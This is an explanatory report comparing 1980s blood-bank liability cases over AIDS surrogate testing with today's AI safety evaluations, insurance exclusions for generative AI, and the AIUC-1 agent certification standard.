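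In December 1983 an FDA official recommended the hepatitis B core antibody test for plasma. Industry representatives proposed a task force to study the idea, and an internal memo from one plasma company described the task force's purpose as delay. A majority of the task force, including the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), rejected the test in March 1984.

The Institute of Medicine concluded that requiring the test in January 1983 would have been reasonable, and that officials "consistently chose the least aggressive option that was justifiable", but it also called the test's value at the time highly uncertain. The stronger criticism is that nobody tried to resolve this uncertainty. Its committee found no sign that anyone had systematically compared the conflicting studies. The AABB could have pressed for a proper trial, or recommended the test only in cities with many AIDS cases,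 where the committee thought it might have been more useful.

### New Jersey: liable for resisting the evidence

William Snyder had open-heart surgery in Paterson, New Jersey, on 23 August 1984 and received infected platelets. After ELISA became available, the AABB sponsored a "look-back" programme to trace earlier donations from people who now tested positive. Snyder's blood bank identified the donor in 1986, and his doctor told him in 1987.

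The AABB was the only defendant left by the time of the trial. After eight weeks, the jury found it negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and 30% responsible for damages of $1.35 million. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to one.

Pollock reasoned that patients cannot check donated blood themselves and have to rely on others, and that the AABB had sought this responsibility. The link between the AABB's advice and the injury was also clearer than in most cases against standards bodies, because the blood bank's medical director testified that he would have used a screening test if the AABB had recommended one.

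The AABB argued that the evidence had been inconclusive. Pollock answered that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, not conclusive proof of it. In his view, the AABB's fault was that it stubbornly rejected persuasive evidence and prolonged the scientific debate, and the court was not punishing it for taking the wrong side. He saw no reason to treat it like a public agency, since it represented an industry with revenues of about $1 billion and had decided against the test in private.

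Justice Garibaldi dissented, agreeing that the AABB owed Snyder a duty but arguing that it should be liable only for acting in bad faith, much as Heidt later proposed for all standards bodies. She pointed out that a soldier infected in a military hospital in December 1983 could not recover damages from the government, although the military had followed essentially the same guidance. She also thought ordinary liability gave the AABB poor incentives, because it would pay damages for its mistakes while the public received most of the benefit when it was right. But she rejected complete immunity because the AABB also lobbied for its industry.

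Garibaldi wanted a new trial on whether the AABB had acted in bad faith. Snyder might have won that trial too, because a jury could have read Bove's remarks about buying time as evidence that the AABB was stalling.

### California: no duty while experts disagree

The California patient, known in court as N.N.V., was ten weeks old when surgeons in San Diego operated on his heart on 6 December 1984. His parents learned in 1989 that one of his blood donors was dying of AIDS. He sued the AABB for failing to recommend surrogate testing, direct questions about donors' sexual behaviour, and donations from a patient's own family and friends.

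The trial judge dismissed the claim without a trial, and the appeal court agreed. Presiding Justice Kremer (1999), in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks*, thought the New Jersey court had asked the wrong question. The AABB had already taken some precautions on the assumption that blood might spread AIDS, so the question was whether the AABB could have foreseen that these three measures would reduce the danger.

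The experts disagreed about the core test. One witness estimated that it might have prevented about 21% of transfusion cases, but he feared it would attract infected donors. N.N.V. had no evidence that his donor would have failed the test, whereas Snyder's jury could conclude that it would have screened out the infected platelets.

Kremer held that a professional medical association should not be liable for choosing among competing scientific opinions before a consensus exists, unless it acts fraudulently or in bad faith. He accused the New Jersey court of relying on hindsight. Timing alone can't explain the different outcomes, because N.N.V.'s operation came more than three months after Snyder's, when the AABB had at least as much evidence.

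Justice Amos agreed that N.N.V. should lose but thought the AABB did owe patients a duty. He wrote that divided expert opinion was a reason to find that the AABB had met its duty, not that it had none. He warned that, under the majority's reasoning, the AABB would have had no duty to recommend even the ELISA test once it was available.

Amos's approach seems the best of the four. It protects a committee that makes a defensible choice when the evidence is uncertain, but still lets a court act if the committee ignores a proven test. It depends, however, on how judges decide what a careful body would have done. The California judges compared the AABB with the other blood organisations and the federal agencies. N.N.V. objected that the blood organisations issued joint statements and were hardly independent, and the FDA's reliance on industry advice strengthens his point. If every member of a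 small profession follows the same leader, their agreement is weak evidence that the leader was careful.

### Acting early or waiting

The two courts were concentrating on different parts of the same sum. A precaution is worth recommending when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm it would then cause, *s* is the share of that harm the precaution would prevent, and *C* is the precaution's cost. Pollock stressed *p* and *H*, since AIDS was nearly always fatal and blood probably carried it. Kremer stressed *s*, because a terrible danger does not justify a test that fails to reduce it.

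Suppose a committee is considering a blood test for a new disease. All the numbers in this example are invented. There is a 20% chance that blood spreads the disease, and if it does, the disease will cause $1 billion of harm over the next year. The test would prevent 40% of that harm and cost $50 million, including the harm done by shortages. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $1 billion × 0.4 = $80 million, which is $30 million more than the cost. The test pays for itself only if it prevents more than 25% of the harm, so whether the committee should adopt it can depend on resolving a dispute over whether it catches 21% or 62% of cases.

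Now suppose that the committee will learn for certain in six months whether blood spreads the disease, and that harm and costs accumulate evenly over the year.

- **Act now and never review:** the expected gain is $30 million, as before.
- **Wait six months:** there is a 20% chance that the committee then adopts the test, preventing $200 million of harm in the second half of the year at a cost of $25 million. The expected gain is 0.2 × $175 million = $35 million.
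- **Act now and drop the test if it proves unnecessary:** the first six months bring an expected benefit of $40 million for $25 million. Adding the $35 million from the second half gives an expected gain of $50 million.

Waiting is slightly better than committing to the test for the whole year, but a temporary recommendation is better than both. If the danger is real, waiting allows $200 million of preventable harm in the first half of the year.

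The result depends on the committee being able to reverse its decision cheaply. If the whole $50 million were an unrecoverable set-up cost, acting at once and waiting would both be worth $30 million. The result also depends on the evidence arriving on time. If the answer took a year, waiting would gain nothing.

The AABB probably had the most reason to support the core test in 1983, once the kits were available in quantity. From April 1984 it expected a direct test within six months, so a blood bank that set up core testing might soon have had to replace it. The direct test, ELISA, took almost a year, and both Snyder and N.N.V. had their operations in that time. The Institute of Medicine recommended that blood banks use a low-risk, partly effective test unless a better one is certain to make it redundant before it does any good.

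### How lawsuits change the committee's choice

The calculation so far assumes that the committee cares equally about everyone. Suppose it also expects to lose $35 million if it makes a choice that somebody can sue over. The table applies this invented figure to the test above and to a weaker one that prevents only 20% of the harm.

| Share prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | No lawsuits | Sued only for omitting the test | Sued only for recommending the test |
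|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $80 million | $50 million | Recommends | Recommends | Declines |
| 20% | $40 million | $50 million | Declines | Recommends | Declines |

If people can sue only over omissions, recommending the weaker test saves the committee $35 million in legal losses. That raises the test's apparent benefit to $75 million, so the committee recommends it even though it costs more than it is worth. If people can sue only over excessive precautions, the apparent cost of either test rises to $85 million, and the committee rejects both.

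A committee that considered only its members' costs, by contrast, would reject both tests if there were no lawsuits, because patients would bear the harm and its members would pay the $50 million. It would still reject them under the threat of losing $35 million over an omission. Such self-interest is the best argument for liability in Snyder's case, although the doctors on the AABB's committees were unpaid volunteers and probably did care about patients.

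A blood standards body is more likely to face claims for omitting a precaution than for recommending one, since the victims of a resulting shortage would be hard to identify. But Kremer noted that if the AABB had recommended donations from relatives, a patient infected by a relative's blood might have sued over that advice. Studies in 1987 and 1988 found no significant difference in risk between such donations and ordinary ones.

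Kremer also worried that liability could either rush or delay a revision. Bove's concern about what "legal authorities" would think suggests that it encouraged delay. The AABB's lawyer also told members in December 1983 that courts often cited the association's standards as evidence of good practice. If the AABB had recommended the core test, any member that did not adopt it would have lost some of the legal protection of following the standards.

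Fear of liability may instead have prompted one company that sold blood products to act early. Alpha Therapeutics began excluding donors from high-risk groups in December 1982, before the Atlanta meeting. The Institute of Medicine suggests that fear of product liability, competition and concern for patients may all have contributed.

The Institute also proposed that the government consider *no-fault compensation*, under which patients harmed by blood products would receive money without having to prove negligence. A committee could then admit that a danger was possible without giving claimants evidence to use against the committee. If manufacturers paid for the scheme through a fee, the industry would still bear some of the cost of infections.

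### What carries over to AI

Many AI safety evaluations are surrogate tests because they measure what a model can do rather than the harm it will cause. Like the hepatitis B core antibody test, they may raise false alarms when scores are high and miss real dangers when scores are low.

Blood banks could eventually check their surrogates. Stanford could test its stored samples with ELISA and count how many discarded donations were infected. AI developers have no comparable direct test for most serious harms, and a new model may make last year's results irrelevant. Deciding how much evidence to demand in AI policy is therefore harder than the choice the AABB faced, because waiting two years might not settle the question.

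Without a decisive test, a committee may also never learn when to drop a precaution. Medical experts have been able to judge this for blood. Cancer Network's *infectious disease testing blood transfusions* reports that a panel recommended ending a surrogate test for a liver enzyme, which wasted about 200,000 usable units of blood a year. The same panel wanted to keep the core test, partly as a surrogate for HIV. An AI committee could at least set a date for reviewing a temporary safeguard and decide in advance what evidence would justify keeping it.

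Transfusion infections were much easier to count than harms from AI. Doctors reported AIDS cases to the CDC, officials knew roughly how many people received blood, and look-back programmes could link patients to donors. The count was late and at first badly misleading, but it improved. There is no such count of AI harms, and some victims, such as rejected job applicants, may not know that software harmed them, so even no-fault compensation would be difficult to run.

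Some of the Institute's advice applies even without a decisive test. It recommended separating the people who estimate a risk from those who decide what to do about it. AI developers commonly do both for their own models. The Institute also recommended that regulators decide in advance which warning signs would trigger action, taking small steps when the evidence was weak and stronger ones as it improved.

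One of its triggers was a company's decision to adopt an extra safeguard. Other companies would then have to do something at least as effective or explain why they hadn't. Under OpenAI's exception for competitors, by contrast, OpenAI can relax its own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

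## Insurance: exclusions for AI and standards written for insurers

Insurers face a problem with AI similar to the one the American Association of Blood Banks had in 1983, when it had to advise its members on a danger that nobody could yet measure. But insurers can exclude the danger from their policies, and US insurers have had standard wording for doing so since January 2026. A few insurers instead sell cover to companies whose AI passes a set of tests.

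An insurer sets a premium by multiplying how often it expects a loss by the average cost of a loss, then adding its expenses and profit. If one shop in 1,000 has a claim each year and the average claim costs $200,000, each shop has to pay at least $200 a year. If the insurer knows only that a shop's chatbot will cause such a claim between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years, the break-even premium could be anywhere from $20 to $2,000.

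The cost of an AI error is also hard to predict. Losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion, partly because insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI.

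Carrier Management (2026) reports that AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But patent and copyright claims were among the largest groups, and "personal injury" in this count means such things as privacy violations. Insurers can therefore learn almost nothing from it about how often a chatbot's advice puts somebody in hospital.

### Wording that many insurers share

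The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for US insurers and files them with state regulators. (It is unrelated to the International Organization for Standardization, which is also called ISO.) Insurers can adopt the forms, change them or write their own. Shared wording makes policies easier to compare, and a court's interpretation of one policy helps settle the meaning of thousands of others.

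*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big I, reports that insurers asked for the AI exclusions. Verisk's staff then wrote them, basing their definition of generative AI on those of government bodies and insurance regulators. The Insurance Services Office published the forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. An insurer, unlike a standards committee, can exclude a risk without knowing which safeguards work. In July 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were three months past their deadline for the EU's AI standards.

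The new forms are *endorsements*, pages that change a policy's terms. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording. The table compares them with a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025.

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Claims it removes | AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Generative |
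| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | Generative |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage | Generative |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Cover for directors and officers, professional errors, and managers of benefit plans | Nearly any claim connected with AI | Almost all |

The three standard forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", and they exclude harm "arising out of" it. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that this wording may exclude harm even if AI was only one of several causes. But National Law Review points out that a definition broad enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous, and that courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer.

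Berkley's exclusion also applies to AI that only predicts or recommends, such as software for ranking job applicants. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text, which extends to alleged uses of AI, anything the insured company has said about AI, and inadequate AI policies or training. The exclusion's definition of AI is almost the same as the EU AI Act's, but Berkley excludes every system that meets the definition, not only high-risk ones.

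These exclusions apply however carefully a company manages its AI. A retailer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 loses the same cover as one that never tested its chatbot. Having to pay for its own mistakes should still encourage a company to be careful, if it has something to lose and knows it is uninsured. Many companies apparently don't know they are uninsured. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that businesses had often lost this protection without notice.

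Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, argues that without exclusions an insurer might refuse to insure a customer at all. A shop would then lose its cover for customers who slip on the floor because it uses a chatbot. This is a fair argument for letting insurers exclude AI, but not for applying the exclusion to a company that can show it has good safeguards.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

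The best count of generative-AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which searched state records and found 4,078 filings by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025.

These are state-level records of filings, so an insurer that operates in 40 states could account for 40 of them. "In force" means only that the insurer may use the wording; its customers' policies may not contain it. AIG, for example, sought permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. The same journalist later described the 2,369 records as policies in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (CGL is commercial general liability). Even Lam did not know in July how many insurers were adopting the forms.

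CSIS adds that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. Much of the industry has therefore prepared to exclude AI, but nobody has published the share of businesses that have lost coverage.

### One injury under different policies

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how to clear a drain, and the chatbot tells her to use bleach and an acid cleaner together. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages her lungs. She sues for negligence, and the chain settles for $400,000 after spending $150,000 on lawyers.

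An ordinary general liability policy covers bodily injury caused by an "occurrence", which means an accident. If the policy doesn't mention AI, insurers call its cover for harm involving AI *silent*. The insurer might argue that wrong advice isn't an accident, or that the advice was a professional service, which these policies usually exclude. Neither argument looks strong against a shop that sells drain cleaner, so the insurer would probably pay the $550,000, less any deductible.

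If the policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer would refuse the claim, and the chain would have to pay the $550,000 itself. Under CG 40 48, the insurer would still have to pay because that form does not exclude bodily injury. Both forms would exclude a defamation claim from a plumber whom the chatbot had falsely called a thief.

The result is less certain if an employee read the chatbot's answer and repeated it to the customer by phone. The insurer could argue that the injury still arose out of generative AI, and the chain could blame its employee for not noticing the danger. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management that there was no leading case yet on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

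The chain would struggle to recover the money elsewhere. Cyber policies mainly cover security and privacy failures, so they may not cover a loss from a chatbot that nobody hacked. AI developers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid them in the previous 12 months, so a chain that paid $6,000 a year could recover at most $6,000 from the developer. Specialist cover exists, but Rosanes reports that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offers a replacement.

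Testudo, a start-up that sells through the Lloyd's market in London, designed a policy to fill this gap by covering bodily injury caused by relying on AI's output. According to Big I, Testudo did not plan to require lengthy audits. That makes the policy easier to buy but gives the chain little reason to test whether its chatbot recommends mixing chemicals.

If the chain were small and uninsured, the customer might never receive her $400,000.

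### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurance against computer crime went through the same sequence more slowly. Older policies sometimes paid for cyber losses because nothing excluded them. Insurers then wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) dates the start of the separate market to 2002, when California required companies to tell people if their personal data had been stolen. People who received these notices sued, and companies wanted insurance against the suits.

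The US government hoped that this market would also make computers safer. At a 2012 meeting of experts, the Department of Homeland Security asked how to make the market grow. The theory was that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, offer discounts for using them and update their requirements every year.

Insurers began to send customers long questionnaires, and some required safeguards such as *multi-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press credits insurers with helping to make it standard practice.

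Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance has done little to improve security. Many companies kept incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A questionnaire could show that a company used multi-factor authentication, but not that some older accounts had been forgotten when it was turned on. Most insurers based prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company with better security paid about the same as its peers. They failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then raised premiums sharply.

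The surge is good evidence that insurers misjudged the risk, but weaker evidence that their requirements failed, since losses might have been higher without them. Companies might also have adopted multi-factor authentication without insurers, because the attacks frightened them. Neither Schwarcz and Wolff nor Tech Policy Press compares losses at similar companies with and without an insurer's requirements. Insurers could make that comparison, because they hold both the questionnaires and the claims. But Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents, since people suing their customers could obtain those records. Fear of litigation may likewise discourage AI developers from reporting near-misses to NIST.

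Even effective cyber requirements would not carry over easily to AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them (92%). She classified the incidents herself, and the result suits her business. But the main point does not depend on the exact percentage, because strong passwords and prompt software updates do not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice about drains.

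### AIUC-1, a standard with a policy attached

Insurers who want to cover AI therefore need new requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, sells insurance for *AI agents*, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. Companies that meet its standard, AIUC-1, released in 2025, can buy a policy.

Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, founded AIUC with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, the former chief operating officer of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported that its latest round raised $40 million.

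AIUC consulted about 250 security and risk managers while preparing the standard, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. The law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE also helped to develop it. Many of the people consulted buy or protect AI systems for large companies, so they know those companies' concerns but have less reason to represent the customers who talk to the agents.

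The standard contains more than 50 requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to AIUC's consortium, describes many of them. For example, a company has to keep one customer's data from reaching another, prevent the agent from using tools unsafely, and guard against the agent helping with chemical or biological weapons. The requirements depend on what an agent can do, so an agent that only writes text has fewer to meet than one that can run code.

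AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. An outside auditor collects evidence about the company's procedures. Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC accredited for this work, says the tests take place every quarter and use scenarios derived from real incidents. The audit is annual.

This schedule suits AI much better than a review every five years, and AIUC can change the text without a vote by national bodies. The amount of testing already varies. Intercom, one of the first certified companies, described more than 1,000 scenarios, while the voice-software company ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, was certified in May.

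In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers mistakes such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. AIUC has said that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and that well-known insurers back them, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give its policy's limit, the premium, or the number of tests its agents failed, so outsiders can't tell how much risk the insurers accepted or whether a better test result would have lowered the premium.

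AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) presents the tests as the source of the "empirical risk profile" that insurers need. The tests can measure how often an agent makes a certain mistake under test conditions, but to set a price, an insurer must also know how often that mistake leads to a claim and what the claim costs. The first policy is ten months old, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of losses from certified and uncertified agents. AIUC-1 is therefore an unproven surrogate test, like the hepatitis test for donated blood in 1983.

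### Who checks AIUC

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and that it earns more if more companies pass. He compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. Fieldguide also has a commercial interest in the standard's success, because auditors can use its software for AIUC-1 audits.

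AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused large claims. This is an advantage over an auditor who collects a fee and bears none of the losses, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. If the insurers behind AIUC pay most of them, AIUC could collect fees on a lenient test for several years before its reputation suffered. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its share of the losses, its test results and the claims that followed.

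Zeltser also found that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company chooses which of its systems to certify. A buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent it will use. ElevenLabs' customers, for instance, build their own agents on its platform, and ElevenLabs estimates that these agents are at most 75% of the way to certification.

### Whether insurers will improve safety standards

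Insurers have helped write successful safety standards before. CSIS recalls that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that its model codes became the basis of many local building laws. Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. The insurers paid for the fires and crashes, so they saved money when a standard prevented some.

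A few insurers are trying something similar with AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures, and Beazley asks customers about their AI governance before offering them cover.

Fire and car insurers had a steady supply of claims to learn from. Driverless cars are starting to produce similar data, as Swiss Re's study of Waymo showed, but chatbot use has no unit comparable to miles driven for measuring how often claims occur.

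AI losses may also arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will rarely exceed 130, so $13 million is nearly always enough. But suppose all the shops use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms every one of them. The average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. A safety standard could reduce the chance of the fault, but the fault might still bankrupt the insurer if it occurred.

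For an insurer, excluding AI is often cheaper than learning how to make it safer. An insurer that earns $1,000 a year from a shop can't spend $10,000 testing the shop's chatbot. It could join other insurers in paying for a shared standard, as the fire insurers did, but each insurer would benefit from the standard even if only the others paid for it. Competition may push some insurers to cover AI, because customers dislike exclusions and may pay extra for cover. But an insurer competing for new customers may skip expensive checks, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to happen with AI.

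The conditions insurers set may protect insurers more than the public. Underwriters now ask for records of bias tests, evaluation results and procedures for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*. If a company's answers become part of the insurance policy, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim because one of them was wrong. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, recommends limiting this to important errors that the company knew about. He also advises risk managers to be more cautious about promising that employees follow an internal policy than about promising that the policy exists. That is prudent for the company, but an insurer learns much less about safety from the existence of an internal policy than from how employees behave.

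Insurers have particularly little influence over the largest AI developers because they cover only a small part of these companies' possible losses and so can't demand much in return. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, far less than the damages plaintiffs sought from it. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds.

Insurers seem most likely to improve standards for narrow uses of AI that produce many small losses, such as customer service or mortgage screening, because they could learn from the claims within a few years and no single error would ruin them. For rare disasters, such as a loss of control over an advanced model, they would have no useful record of claims and strong reasons to exclude the risk.

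AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would create better incentives than letting developers choose and pay their certifiers, since an insurer that approved a dangerous system would have to pay for the harm. The argument applies more clearly to independent insurers than to a company like AIUC, which also sells the certificate.

A legislature can require developers to buy insurance, but it can't easily make insurers sell it at an affordable price. In 1957, after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power plants in full, Congress agreed to limit the operators' liability and support their cover with public money. Similar support for AI could make a market possible, but insurers would then have less to lose from a weak standard. Companies need insurance only for harm they might have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft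 Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for advanced AI, makes this point and warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. A broad safe harbour would therefore reduce developers' need for insurance, which would give insurers less reason to write better standards.
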